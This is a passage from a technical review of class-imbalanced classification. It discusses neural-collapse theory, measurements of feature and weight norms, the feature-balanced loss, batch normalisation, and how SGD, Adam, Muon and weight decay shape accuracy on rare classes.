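The difference in margins shrinks as the dataset grows. Hong and Ling prove for their version of the model that the logits become symmetric if the class sizes grow with R fixed and the regularisation weakens in proportion to 1/N. They conclude that the weights and features become symmetric too, but this doesn't follow, because in SELI the logits are perfectly symmetric and the lengths still differ by factors of 2.4 and 2.9.

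Whether a real dataset is near the threshold depends heavily on λ_H. Dang and colleagues ran one of their CIFAR-10 tests with 30,000 images, λ_W = 0.0001 and λ_H = 0.00001. These values give C = 1, while the smallest class had 1,000 images. For CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100, with a common weight decay of 0.0005, the formula gives the following comparison between the class of 50 images and the class of 5,000.

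| λ_H | C (images) | Features of the smallest class, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.9 | 2.5 times as long |
| 0.0005 | 43 | 1.1 times as long |
| 0.0006 | 51 | Zero |

Ordinary training has no λ_H, because the usual loss does not penalise features directly. The theory allows all three outcomes in the table and does not determine which one applies to a standard network.

### Minority collapse

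When tail classes are smaller than the threshold, their weight vectors merge completely. This is the minority collapse mentioned earlier, a term Fang, He, Long and Su introduced in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model* (2021). "Layer-peeled model" is another name for the unconstrained features model. According to a summary by Thrampoulidis and colleagues, Fang and colleagues proved that the cosine between tail weight vectors approaches 1 as R goes to infinity, and in simulations it reached 1 at a finite R. In real networks, collapse required an R of more than 1,000 with weight decay of 0.0005, but only about 100 with weight decay ten times as strong.

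In the solution of Dang and colleagues, the collapsed weight vectors all equal one nonzero vector that points away from the features of the classes that have not collapsed. With five head and five tail classes, this vector is about a quarter as long as a head class's weight vector. The tail features, however, shrink to zero.

Hong and Ling found the exact threshold for collapse when features can be negative. The tail classes collapse when their size falls below N² λ_W λ_H, which is almost the same as C. They first merge into a single group that the model still separates from the head classes, so their features need not vanish immediately.

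They tested the threshold by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with an added penalty on the features. With five classes of 500 images and five of 100, the theory predicted that the tail classes would collapse together at √(λ_W λ_H) = 0.0033, and they did. In another series, they held this quantity at 0.005 and enlarged the head classes while keeping the tail classes at 100 images. Collapse occurred at about 300 images per head class, as predicted. An imbalance of only 3 to 1 is therefore enough if the regularisation is strong. The theory was less accurate about complete collapse, in which the head classes become indistinguishable too. It predicted complete collapse at 0.0075 in the first series, but this had already happened by 0.0069.

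Thrampoulidis and colleagues prove that no finite imbalance causes collapse if λ is below ½. This result is compatible with those of Fang and colleagues and of Hong and Ling. Much of the apparent disagreement with Fang and colleagues on weak regularisation comes from how the two papers scale the loss. Thrampoulidis and colleagues sum the loss over all N examples, while Fang and colleagues average it, so λ = ½ in the first convention equals 1/(2N) in the second. With the averaged loss, adding head examples therefore lowers the threshold until a fixed λ exceeds it. Hong and Ling's threshold, on the summed scale, is the square root of the tail class size, which is always at least 1 and so above ½.

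Without regularisation, the tail weight vectors align very slowly as the imbalance ratio R grows. For ten classes in SELI, the cosine between them is 0.34 at R = 100 and reaches 0.9 only when R is about 17,000.

Wang and colleagues call minority collapse a common failure mode of long-tailed training. This may be true in a loose sense, since tail weight vectors point in more similar directions than head weight vectors do. Strict collapse is harder to reconcile with ordinary results, because a network with identical weight vectors for several classes must misclassify many of those classes' training images. The networks that Thrampoulidis and colleagues trained at R = 100, with weight decay of 0.0005, fitted all their tail training images, so strict minority collapse did not cause their errors on test images.

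*Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains features by comparing examples with one another. The proof covers one head class and several equally rare tail classes, and guarantees collapse once the head class's share of the data exceeds a threshold.

### The order can reverse during training

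All these predictions concern the end of training. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) analyzes the unconstrained features model from the start of training, using squared loss because it allows an exact solution. The model learns the same distinctions that determine the lengths in SELI, and each takes time inversely proportional to its strength. With ten classes and R = 100, the model takes ten times as long to learn to tell tail classes apart as head classes.

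Their equations imply that the order of the feature norms reverses during training. Once the model has separated the head classes from one another and from the tail group, but before it can tell tail classes apart, a tail feature has a squared length of 0.1/7.11, or 0.014, while a head feature is already at its final squared length of 0.094. Tail features are then 0.39 times as long as head features, and by the end of training they are 2.9 times as long. Head classes have longer weight vectors in both stages, by a factor of 3.5 in the intermediate stage and 2.4 at the end.

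Even without minority collapse, a network could learn features with small norms for tail classes just because training stopped too early, and this would not contradict SELI. This may matter a lot in practice, since the model learns the tail classes last.

Zhao and Thrampoulidis tested the predicted learning order on a small convolutional network trained by cross-entropy on four classes of MNIST digits, two with 100 images and two with 10. The network told the head classes apart by step 40, separated head from tail by step 150 and told the tail classes apart at step 183. This order matches the theory, but the timing does not: separating head from tail should take only about 1.35 times as long as telling the head classes apart, and it took almost four times as long. They tracked classifications, not norms, so the predicted reversal in feature length still needs a direct test.

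Giving rare classes more weight in the loss changes when the model learns each distinction. Zhao and Thrampoulidis show that with weights inversely proportional to the square root of class size, the model learns all the distinctions at about the same rate. The final solution stays the same because the model can fit every label exactly with or without the weights.

*Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) proves that the minimum of a reweighted loss has the fully symmetric geometry of balanced data when every feature and weight vector is fixed at length 1. The reweighting averages the loss within each class before averaging over classes, so each example has weight 1/n_k. This seems to contradict the conclusion above, but because the lengths are fixed, the theorem doesn't show which class would have longer vectors if they could vary.

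### What the model leaves out

The prediction that rare classes have longer features assumes a separate penalty on each example's feature. In a real network, weight decay instead penalizes the shared parameters that produce all the features, and this penalty doesn't grow a hundredfold when a class has a hundred times as many images. The network also can't lengthen the features of one rare class without affecting similar images from other classes.

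The prediction for weight vectors has a firmer basis than the prediction for features, because the model's weight vectors are the same objects as a real network's and weight decay does act on them. This may be why Thrampoulidis and colleagues found a better fit for weights than for features. Two other groups, Hong and Ling, and Dang and colleagues, got closer agreement on several aspects of the geometry, but they added a feature penalty to the training loss to match the model. Their experiments show that the mathematics carries over to deep networks when its main assumption holds, but not that it describes standard training.

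Real training is also much shorter than the theory assumes. Kim and Kim tracked weight norms in a ResNet-32 trained for 180 epochs, and Dang and colleagues trained most of their networks for 4,000. Thrampoulidis and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent on the unconstrained features model itself for 100,000 epochs, and the solution still approached SELI slowly, especially at high imbalance. Nobody has proved that gradient descent without regularisation always reaches SELI.

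The model's most important omission for explaining long-tailed errors is test data. It has no inputs, so it cannot predict the features of an image outside the training set. Thrampoulidis and colleagues used the same class sizes for all three datasets, with 5,000 images in each head class and 50 in each tail class at R = 100, so the model predicts the same norms, angles and margins for all three. These are the test errors of their ResNet-18 networks.

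| Dataset | Head test error (%) | Tail test error (%) | Error on the same tail classes with balanced training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.02 | 6.18 | 0.73 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4.78 | 28.58 | 6.72 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.68 | 98.1 | 13.76 |

Fifty images are nearly enough to recognise a digit but almost useless for recognising an animal or a vehicle. Class size alone cannot explain this difference, so it must come from how well the features of those 50 images represent the rest of their class.

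## What do measurements of image features show?

On training images, rare classes can have much longer features than common ones, as the unconstrained features model predicts. But this depends on the training setup and doesn't seem to hold for test images. There is less evidence about features than about weight vectors, and the studies measured different things.

Hasegawa and Sato (*Exploring Weight Balancing on Long-Tailed Recognition Problem*, 2023) and Sharma, Xian and colleagues (*Learning Prototype Classifiers for Long-Tailed Recognition*, 2023) measured the length of each class's mean training feature vector. Thrampoulidis and colleagues compared the whole arrangement of class means with their SELI prediction. Li and colleagues, who proposed the feature-balanced loss, plotted feature lengths on test images. Bao, Kang and colleagues (*Normalizing Batch Normalization for Long-Tailed Recognition*,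 2025) measured the strength of individual entries of the feature vector, called channels, with all classes combined.

All five groups looked at the last hidden layer. Their baseline networks used ordinary cross-entropy and stochastic gradient descent with momentum.

| Study | Data | Network | Images measured | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hasegawa and Sato | CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT, mini-ImageNet-LT | ResNet-34 | Training, with a remark on test images | Length of each class's mean feature |
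| Sharma and colleagues | CIFAR-100-LT | ResNet-32 | Training | Length of each class's mean feature |
| Thrampoulidis and colleagues | CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with step imbalance | ResNet-18, VGG-13 | Training | Lengths and angles of class means |
| Li and colleagues | CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT | ResNet-32 | Test | Feature length by class |
| Bao and colleagues | ImageNet-LT | ResNet-50 | Test | Strength of each channel |

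The length of a class's mean feature can be smaller than the average length of its features. For example, the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have length 1, but their mean, (0.5, 0.5), has length of about 0.71. The two measures are close only when the features point in nearly the same direction.

### Training images

Hasegawa and Sato trained networks with and without weight decay at an imbalance ratio of 100. Without weight decay, the length of a class's mean feature had almost no relation to class size. When they used weight decay, the mean features of common classes were one-fifth to one-half as long as those of rare classes. Common classes also had shorter mean features when they replaced cross-entropy with a class-balanced loss, which gives rare examples more weight.

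The theory predicts a factor of about three at this imbalance ratio, which roughly matches the measured effect. The comparison is loose, though, because these networks had no direct penalty on features. Hasegawa and Sato also used strong weight decay. On the two CIFAR datasets it was 0.005, ten times the value in the SELI experiments.

These networks still made most of their errors on rare classes. On CIFAR-100-LT with weight decay, accuracy was 75.9% for classes with more than 100 training images and 13.9% for classes with fewer than 20, even though the rare classes had longer training features. Without weight decay, the lengths showed no pattern and the gap was smaller, with accuracies of 64.6% and 11.9%. On CIFAR-10-LT, weight decay instead reduced the gap from 40 to 28 points. Weight decay affects much besides feature lengths, so neither comparison isolates the effect of length. But the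 CIFAR-100-LT network trained with weight decay shows that accuracy can be much lower on rare classes even when their training features aren't short.

Sharma and colleagues also trained with strong weight decay on CIFAR-100-LT, but their result differed from Hasegawa and Sato's. The lengths of the class means were far from equal but did not follow class size, while the classifier's weight norms in the same network did. Whatever the reason for the disagreement, this is direct evidence that shorter weight vectors for rare classes don't imply shorter features.

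The two studies differ in ways that could matter. Sharma and colleagues used a smaller network, chose the strength of weight decay by an automated search, and trained for 200 epochs instead of 320. The extra epochs might be important if rare-class features lengthen last, as the theory suggests, but neither group tested this.

The part of the feature vector that all classes share can also hide differences in length between class means. Suppose two common classes have the mean features (10, 1, 0) and (10, −1, 0), and two rare classes have (10, 0, 3) and (10, 0, −3). The rare means are only 4% longer, but they are three times as long after subtracting the average of all four, (10, 0, 0). The theory's predictions are about these centred means, whereas Hasegawa and Sato's definition of a class mean includes the shared part. They also found that, without weight decay, features of different classes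 point in similar directions, which suggests that the shared part is large. This shared part could therefore be hiding a relation between length and class size in those networks too.

### How closely do features fit the SELI prediction?

Thrampoulidis and colleagues centred their class means and computed the dot product of every pair. The resulting table has the squared lengths of the means on its diagonal and information about the angles between them elsewhere. They scaled this table and the predicted one to the same overall size, then measured the distance between the two. They did the same for the weight vectors.

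In networks trained for 350 epochs, the distance to SELI fell during training and was consistently smaller than the distance to the symmetric arrangement of balanced data. The fit to SELI improved more slowly at higher imbalance ratios and was worse for features than for weights. The networks were trained on 25,250 images at every ratio from 1 to 100, so smaller datasets can't explain the effect of imbalance.

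The same two weaknesses appeared in their runs on the unconstrained features model, so real networks' limited freedom to set their features can't fully explain the mismatch. Slow optimisation probably causes some of it.

The order of the lengths can still be right when the fit is poor, because the distance combines lengths with angles. Thrampoulidis and colleagues report that norms matched the predictions better than angles did. Hasegawa and Sato cite that work as an earlier observation of the same pattern, shorter features for common classes, in step-imbalanced data.

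### Why might test features differ?

Of the five groups, only Hasegawa and Sato report whether the pattern in their training features also occurs in test features. They state in one sentence that it does not. They do not say whether the test features of rare classes were shorter than those of common classes or about the same length.

One possible cause is memorisation. When a class has only a few training images, a network can produce long features for them by responding to details of those particular images that new images of the class often lack. Suppose, for example, that the training features have length 3 for a rare class and 1 for a common class. If new images trigger the learned response at 20% of its strength for the rare class and 90% for the common class, the test features have lengths 0.6 and 0.9, so the rare class has the longer features in training but the shorter ones at test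 time.

Misclassified images could also remove the pattern without making rare-class features especially short. If the network misclassifies a rare animal as a common one, the image's feature will probably resemble the common animal's in length as well as direction. Hasegawa and Sato's CIFAR-100-LT network with weight decay misclassified 86% of test images from the rarest group, so that group's average length would mostly reflect features resembling those of other classes.

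The third possibility is an artefact of averaging. Hasegawa and Sato measured the distance between classes relative to the spread within each class, and for the same network this ratio was about 28,700 on training images and 107 on test images. Test features of one class are therefore much more scattered, and scattered vectors have a shorter mean even if their individual lengths don't change. The shortening would be greatest for the classes with the most scattered test features, which are likely to be the rare ones. Comparing the average length of individual features with the length of their mean would separate this effect from a real change in length.

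Without biases, a feature's length doesn't affect the predicted class, so none of these explanations makes short test features the cause of an error. Short features on rare test images would more likely be a symptom of the network's failure to recognise those images.

### The feature-balanced loss

Li and colleagues nevertheless set out to improve accuracy by making tail features longer. In training, their feature-balanced loss replaces each logit z_j with

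z_j − α λ_j / ‖h‖, where λ_j = log(n_max / n_j)

Here n_max is the size of the largest class and n_j is the size of class j. The factor α grows with the square of the epoch number, so training focuses on common classes first. On CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100, λ_j is zero for the largest class and 4.6 for the smallest. With α = 1, the smallest class's logit drops by 0.92 for a feature of length 5 and by 0.46 for a feature of length 10.

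Differentiating the loss shows what the extra term does to a feature of correct class y. Its contribution to the derivative with respect to ‖h‖ is

(α / ‖h‖²) (Σ_j p_j λ_j − λ_y)

For the rarest class, λ_y is the largest of the λ values, so this is negative and training lengthens the feature. For the largest class, λ_y is zero, so the extra term shortens the feature. So the loss pushes feature norms in the intended direction.

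But it also changes the logits directly. Since λ_j equals log n_max − log n_j, and log n_max is the same for every class, softmax gives the same probabilities if we add (α/‖h‖) log n_j to each logit. At a fixed feature length, this is the training form of additive logit adjustment, which shifts logits according to class frequency. The network can offset the reduction in rare-class logits by lengthening those classes' features, but it can also rotate their features or weight vectors, lengthen the weight vectors, or raise any biases. Accuracy on rare classes could therefore improve even if no feature changed in length.

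| Dataset | Cross-entropy (%) | Additive logit adjustment (%) | Feature-balanced loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, R = 100 | 71.07 | 80.92 | 82.46 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, R = 100 | 39.43 | 43.89 | 45.22 |
| ImageNet-LT | 44.51 | 50.44 | 50.70 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 63.80 | 66.36 | 69.90 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, the feature-balanced loss gains 11.4 points of accuracy over cross-entropy, while additive logit adjustment, which has no term for feature length, gains 9.9. Li and colleagues saw changes about as large as this 1.5-point difference when they changed the schedule for α. Accuracy was 80.79%, slightly below additive logit adjustment, when α followed a cosine curve instead of a parabola, and only 75.97% when α decreased during training.

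The method's advantage over logit adjustment nearly disappears on ImageNet-LT. On iNaturalist it is 3.5 points, which is stronger evidence, but the method combines a shift, a schedule and a dependence on length, so the gain may not come from length. A cleaner test would be to replace ‖h‖ in the formula with a constant and keep everything else the same. Li and colleagues don't report this test.

The accuracy changes in individual classes also look like those a frequency-based shift would produce. On CIFAR-10-LT, accuracy on the smallest class rose from 44.6% to 81.9%, while accuracy on each of the two largest classes fell by about three percentage points.

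Li and colleagues also plotted feature lengths during training for two head and two tail classes in each dataset. On CIFAR-10-LT, the lengths settled very early for the head classes but kept changing for the tail classes. On CIFAR-100-LT, they kept changing for all four classes, which the researchers attribute to a shortage of training images even in the head classes.

Li and colleagues mainly observed that, on CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100, the difference in feature length between the two losses was larger for rarer classes, with the new loss giving longer tail features. This doesn't establish which classes had longer features under plain cross-entropy. If cross-entropy gave lengths of 10 for the head and 12 for the tail, and the new loss gave 11 and 16, the tail would have gained more even though its features were already longer. Li and colleagues describe the new loss as removing a bias towards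 head classes, but they never state how head and tail lengths compared under cross-entropy, so their paper is weak support for the claim that cross-entropy gives rare classes shorter features.

### Batch normalisation and weak channels

Errors on rare classes could also come from weak responses in particular channels, even if the feature vectors as a whole are not short. Bao and colleagues trace this weakness to batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales every channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over a batch of images. The layer then multiplies each channel by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Images of common classes mostly determine the learned scale and shift, so Bao and colleagues argue that channels useful mainly for rare classes stay weak. In one example, the network mistakes a fountain pen, a rare class, for an eraser, a common one. The channels specific to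 fountain pens respond to the image, but too weakly to determine the prediction.

To look for such channels, they switched off channels of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-LT and recorded the loss of accuracy.

| Channels switched off | Change in tail accuracy (points) | Change in head accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-specific | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| Frequent-specific | −0.2 | −1.3 |
| Common to both | −2.8 | −6.1 |

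The first two rows are partly circular, because Bao and colleagues sorted channels into these groups by how much switching them off hurt performance on each kind of class. Tail accuracy was also only 6.3% before any channels were switched off. The third row suggests that rare classes depend heavily on channels they share with common classes.

Channel strengths were more uneven in this network than in one trained on the full ImageNet. The difference could be due to imbalance, the amount of data, or both, since the full dataset has about eleven times as many training images. Uneven channel strength is also compatible with the long training features that Hasegawa and Sato found. Bao and colleagues averaged each channel over test images of all classes, so the channels unique to a rare class could be weak on average even if that class had a long feature vector.

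Their remedy treats a layer's scales as one vector, fixes its length at 1 and multiplies it by a single learned number. It does the same with the shifts. The variance of the channels' standard deviations fell from 0.152 to 0.074, and accuracy on ImageNet-LT rose from 42.2% to 47.3%. Both tail classes (6.3% to 13.4%) and head classes (64.2% to 67.1%) improved. On balanced versions of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the method changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points, which suggests that it corrects something specific to imbalanced training.

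It is less clear that the correction works by evening out the channels. Adding the learned multiplier without fixing the vector's length raised accuracy to 44.9%, which accounts for more than half of the full gain. When Bao and colleagues normalised each image's features separately, tail accuracy rose to 10.4% if they normalised across channels at each position, but fell to 0.9% if they normalised across channels and positions together. Putting features on a common scale can evidently help or hurt rare classes, depending on how it is done.

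An experiment by Hasegawa and Sato gives a further reason for doubt. They gave every batch-normalisation channel in a network the same fixed scale and a shift of zero, then compared it with a network that learned these values under weight decay. Both networks had classifier weight vectors of equal length, fixed before training. On CIFAR-100-LT, accuracy on the rarest group was 16.2% with equal scales and 15.5% with learned ones. On CIFAR-10-LT, it was 58.9% with equal scales and 59.1% with learned ones. Strong weight decay may already have removed whatever problem Bao and colleagues' method corrects. Even so, the CIFAR-100-LT network with equal channel scales and equal weight norms correctly classified 75.2% of test images from the largest classes, about 59 points more than from the rarest.

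## Do the optimiser and weight decay change the pattern?

The optimiser determines how far each weight moves in response to a gradient. Most of the image classifiers described so far were trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum, which applies one learning rate to a running average of recent gradients. This recipe is still standard. For example, *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) uses it with weight decay of 0.0005 on long-tailed CIFAR, on the grounds that SGD generalises better than optimisers such as Adam in image classification. The link between class size and weight norm might therefore come partly from the training recipe and not from cross-entropy alone.

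### Adam can reverse the order

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues, 2021) compared momentum SGD with Adam by training a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10-LT and CIFAR-100-LT at R = 100 and averaging the weight norms over five runs. With momentum SGD, the norms closely followed class frequency, as in earlier studies. With Adam, they were either unrelated to class frequency or larger for rarer classes.

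SGD and Adam reached comparable balanced error. If short weight vectors caused most long-tailed errors, the Adam networks should have done clearly better, because their rare-class vectors were longer. The similar error is good evidence against a simple version of the norm explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Two networks can have the same average error with different errors on individual classes, and Adam might have other weaknesses that cancel the benefit of longer vectors. Menon and colleagues also list training settings only for SGD, so the Adam networks could have used a different weight decay.

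A later study removes the doubt about weight decay. In *Long-Tailed Recognition on Binary Networks by Calibrating A Pre-trained Model*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained binary networks on CIFAR-100 at R = 100. These networks save computation by restricting most weights to +1 or −1.

| Optimiser | Weight decay | Classes with longer weight vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Yes | Common | 13.24% |
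| SGD | No | Common | 15.46% |
| Adam | No | Rare | Over 30% |

The last two rows differ in the optimiser but not in weight decay, so weight decay can't explain the reversal. However, the SGD network was so inaccurate that it may have been at an earlier stage of learning. Menon and colleagues' comparison doesn't have this problem, because their networks had similar error. Rare classes also had the longer vectors in a full-precision version of the same network trained with Adam, though the differences were smaller, so the reversal isn't specific to binary weights.

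Kim and colleagues suspect that the reversal explains why a correction from Kang and colleagues, which shrinks the longest weight vectors the most, reached only 5.56% accuracy on this dataset. Such a correction does hurt rare classes when they have the longest vectors. But another method, which doesn't rely on the norms in this way, reached only 3.40%, so something else in the set-up may have caused the low accuracy.

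Momentum is a less likely cause of the usual order. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes an argument by Tang and colleagues that, on long-tailed data, common classes dominate the running average of gradients and pull later updates in their direction. This could well affect the layers that all classes share. But Adam also keeps a running average of gradients, and it produced a different order.

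### How Adam enlarges rare updates

Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then subtracts η m/(√v + ε) from the parameter. Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ control how quickly old gradients fade, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.)

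Suppose one parameter has a steady gradient of 1 and another has a steady gradient of 0.01. With a learning rate of 0.001, SGD moves the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.00001 in one step. Adam divides each parameter's average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so both parameters move by 0.001. This division cancels any constant factor in the gradient, including one that comes from class frequency.

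Networks usually learn from small batches, so most updates include no examples of a rare class. Suppose the class's examples produce a gradient g in a fraction q of batches and zero in the rest. The gradient then averages about qg and its square about qg², so Adam's average step is about η√q, while SGD's is ηqg. In CIFAR-100-LT at R = 100, with batches of 128, the largest class appears in nearly every batch and the smallest in about 6% of them. If both classes are fitted equally well, the attraction from a class's own examples is 100 times stronger for the largest class than for the smallest under SGD, but only about 4 times stronger under Adam.

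This estimate leaves out repulsion, which affects every weight vector in every batch. It also explains why class frequency matters less under Adam, but not why rare classes end up with longer vectors. Kim and colleagues suggest that the longer vectors may come from Adam's larger effective learning rates for rare classes.

### Why rare words slow down SGD

The research on Adam and rare classes began with language models. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) asked why Adam outperforms SGD by so much more on text than on images. A language model is a classifier whose classes are the possible next tokens (words or parts of words). The frequency of the k-th most common word is roughly proportional to 1/k, so rare words together make up a large share of the text. In CIFAR-10-LT at R = 100, by contrast,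 the two smallest classes together have about 1% of the training images, so failing to fit them would hardly change the average training loss.

Their simplest example has one parameter w_k per class and a loss of ½w_k², weighted by the class's frequency π_k. Gradient descent with step size α multiplies w_k by 1 − απ_k at each step. The most common class limits α, because its parameter becomes unstable first as α grows. With frequencies of 0.5 and 0.005 and a step size of 2, the common class's parameter reaches 0 in one step, while the rare class's parameter takes 69 steps to halve. Sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so it moves every parameter by the same amount regardless of class frequency.

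Kunstner and colleagues also analyse a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on data where all examples of a class have the same feature vector and each class's vector lies along its own coordinate axis. In continuous time, the loss of class k under gradient descent falls as 1/(π_k t), where π_k is the class's frequency, so a class that is 100 times rarer takes 100 times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on class frequency.

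The same equations determine the weight norms. Sign descent raises each class's weight on its own axis and lowers its weights on all other axes by the same amount, so all the weight vectors have equal lengths. The earlier example had two classes of 100 examples and one class of a single example, with features at right angles. One step of gradient descent gives the common classes longer weight vectors and a margin of 0.50, against 0.005 for the rare class. Sign descent gives all three classes equal weight lengths and margins if the features lie along the axes. Kunstner and colleagues acknowledge that this alignment favours sign descent.

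They reproduced the slow learning of rare classes in several kinds of network:

- In GPT2-Small, a language model trained on Wikipedia text, SGD made little or no progress on the rarest words, while Adam made progress on words of every frequency.
- To the ten digits of MNIST, with about 5,000 images each, they added about 10,000 classes of five images each by drawing barcodes in the corners of existing images. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the half of the data in rare classes, and Adam learned both halves.
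- On a uniform subset of ImageNet, SGD and Adam trained a ResNet-18 about equally well. Adam did better on a subset with class frequencies proportional to 1/k.

The gap also appeared when each update used the full dataset, so it doesn't depend on rare classes being missing from small batches. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped SGD.

These experiments mainly measured training loss, which may be why they don't conflict with Menon and colleagues' finding that SGD and Adam have similar test error on CIFAR. On a small image dataset, SGD can make hundreds of passes, enough to fit even the rare training images. Once both optimisers have fit them, Adam's faster start no longer matters much, and the remaining errors are failures to generalise.

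Rapid memorisation might also explain the longer rare-class vectors. In a linear model trained on random inputs, Kunstner and colleagues found that Adam fitted rare classes faster than common ones. A few examples can pull a weight vector in a consistent direction, while the pulls from hundreds of varied examples partly cancel out. Once Adam has removed most of the disadvantage of being rare, this consistency could make the rare vector grow faster.

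Menon and colleagues instead point to research on which solution each optimiser tends to reach when many fit the training data. In linear models, gradient descent approaches the solution with the largest margin for a given Euclidean norm of the weights, while Adam approaches the one with the largest margin for a given size of the largest weight. There is therefore less reason to expect Adam to produce any particular order of Euclidean norms. But this doesn't predict a reversal, and neither explanation has been tested directly.

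### Muon and spectral methods

Muon is a newer optimiser that treats each layer's weights as a matrix instead of a list of separate numbers. It uses a singular value decomposition to split the running average of the gradients into directions, each with a strength, and then sets every strength to 1. Directions that matter only to rare classes therefore get updates as large as those for the dominant directions.

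Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analyse a version without momentum, called spectral gradient descent. Their model is a linear classifier with squared loss, and the class means are at right angles. If the means have length 1, the noise has variance σ² and class c has frequency p_c, then the length of its weight vector under gradient descent is

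a_c (1 − e^(−(p_c + σ²)t)), where a_c = p_c/(p_c + σ²)

and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Under spectral gradient descent, the length is simply t until it reaches a_c, where it stays. With σ² = 0.125 and the three class frequencies from one of their examples, the formulas give these lengths:

| Class frequency | Gradient descent at t = 0.6 | Spectral descent at t = 0.6 | Both at the end |
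|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.60 | 0.62 |

Partway through training, the norms reflect class frequency under gradient descent but not under spectral descent. By the end, the rarest class has the shortest vector under both optimisers. This shared result depends on squared loss, which has a single best solution in this setting. Unregularised cross-entropy can keep falling as the weights grow, so the optimiser can also affect their final direction.

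Vasudeva and colleagues tested Muon on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 in which common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones. They compared it with two other momentum methods, one that fixes the overall size of each update and one that uses only the signs. All three had similar accuracy on common classes, but Muon was more accurate on rare ones, especially early in training.

Muon's advantage over Adam is less clear. On images that pair a digit with a vehicle, where the digit is a misleading clue to the label in 5% of cases, Muon did better at first but Adam nearly caught up. On MultiNLI, a language benchmark, Adam was slightly better in accuracy on the worst-performing group of examples. On a collection of short stories, Muon learned both frequent and rare tokens faster than Adam. Explicitly reweighting the loss balanced learning more strongly than Muon, but it requires knowing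 the class or group sizes. These comparisons concern accuracy, so they don't show whether Muon reverses the order of the weight norms.

*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) makes a stronger case for Muon in language models. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), research on heavy-tailed text shows that Muon learns tail classes better than Adam and matches it on head classes. In a simplified one-layer model, Muon learns all classes at similar rates, while Adam can leave large differences between them, depending on how the model represents its inputs. This fits Kunstner and colleagues' warning about coordinate axes, because Adam rescales each weight separately, and how well it compensates for rarity therefore depends on which weights the classes share.

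### Weight decay and weight balancing

Weight decay multiplies every weight by the same number, slightly below 1, at each SGD step. All class vectors therefore shrink by the same percentage, so decay alone would leave the ratios between their norms unchanged. Any balancing must come from how the loss gradients change as the weights shrink.

Alshammari and colleagues nevertheless made weight decay the centre of a method called weight balancing. In the first stage, they train the whole network with cross-entropy and carefully tuned weight decay. In the second, they freeze the feature extractor and retrain the classifier with a class-balanced loss. This stage also uses weight decay and MaxNorm, a cap on the length of each class's weight vector. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-100-LT at R = 100, in per cent:

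| Training | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1, no weight decay | 64.05 | 35.80 | 11.43 | 38.38 |
| Stage 1, tuned weight decay | 76.94 | 44.28 | 12.17 | 46.08 |
| Then cross-entropy and weight decay | 76.97 | 45.94 | 14.00 | 47.22 |
| Then class-balanced loss | 77.00 | 45.89 | 13.60 | 47.09 |
| Then class-balanced loss and weight decay | 72.77 | 49.74 | 31.80 | 52.42 |
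| Then all three, with MaxNorm | 72.60 | 51.86 | 32.63 | 53.35 |

Tuning weight decay in the first stage raises overall accuracy by 7.7 points, but accuracy on few-shot classes by less than one point. In the second stage, neither weight decay nor the class-balanced loss improves few-shot accuracy much on its own, but using both raises it by almost 20 points.

The same pattern appears on ImageNet-LT. Few-shot accuracy rises from 12.5% to 14.2% in the first stage and then to 41.5% with the full second stage. Overall accuracy rises from 38.0% to 48.6% and then to 53.9%. The first gain in overall accuracy is overstated because the starting network has no weight decay. Alshammari and colleagues quote an ordinary baseline from earlier work that reaches 44.4%. Their CIFAR-100-LT figures are probably a little optimistic too, because they tuned the settings on the same images they used for the final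 test.

The norms don't change in proportion to accuracy. In Alshammari and colleagues' plots, weight decay in the first stage only slightly reduces the imbalance in norms between classes, even though overall accuracy rises a lot. Their final network has nearly equal norms, slightly larger for rare classes, but it is still correct more than twice as often on many-shot classes as on few-shot ones.

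### Why weight balancing works

Hasegawa and Sato traced the gains in the two stages to different causes. In the first stage, weight decay separates the features of different classes, which otherwise tend to point in similar directions. On CIFAR-100-LT test images, it raised the ratio of between-class to within-class variation from 41.6 to 107. Most of the improvement remained when they applied weight decay only to the convolutional layers, so it doesn't depend mainly on shrinking the classifier's weights.

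They also found that using the class-balanced loss from the start is harmful. Without weight decay, it reduced the ratio on test images to 24.2 and overall accuracy from 38.5% to 26.1%. This supports training the extractor on the natural class frequencies and correcting the classifier afterwards.

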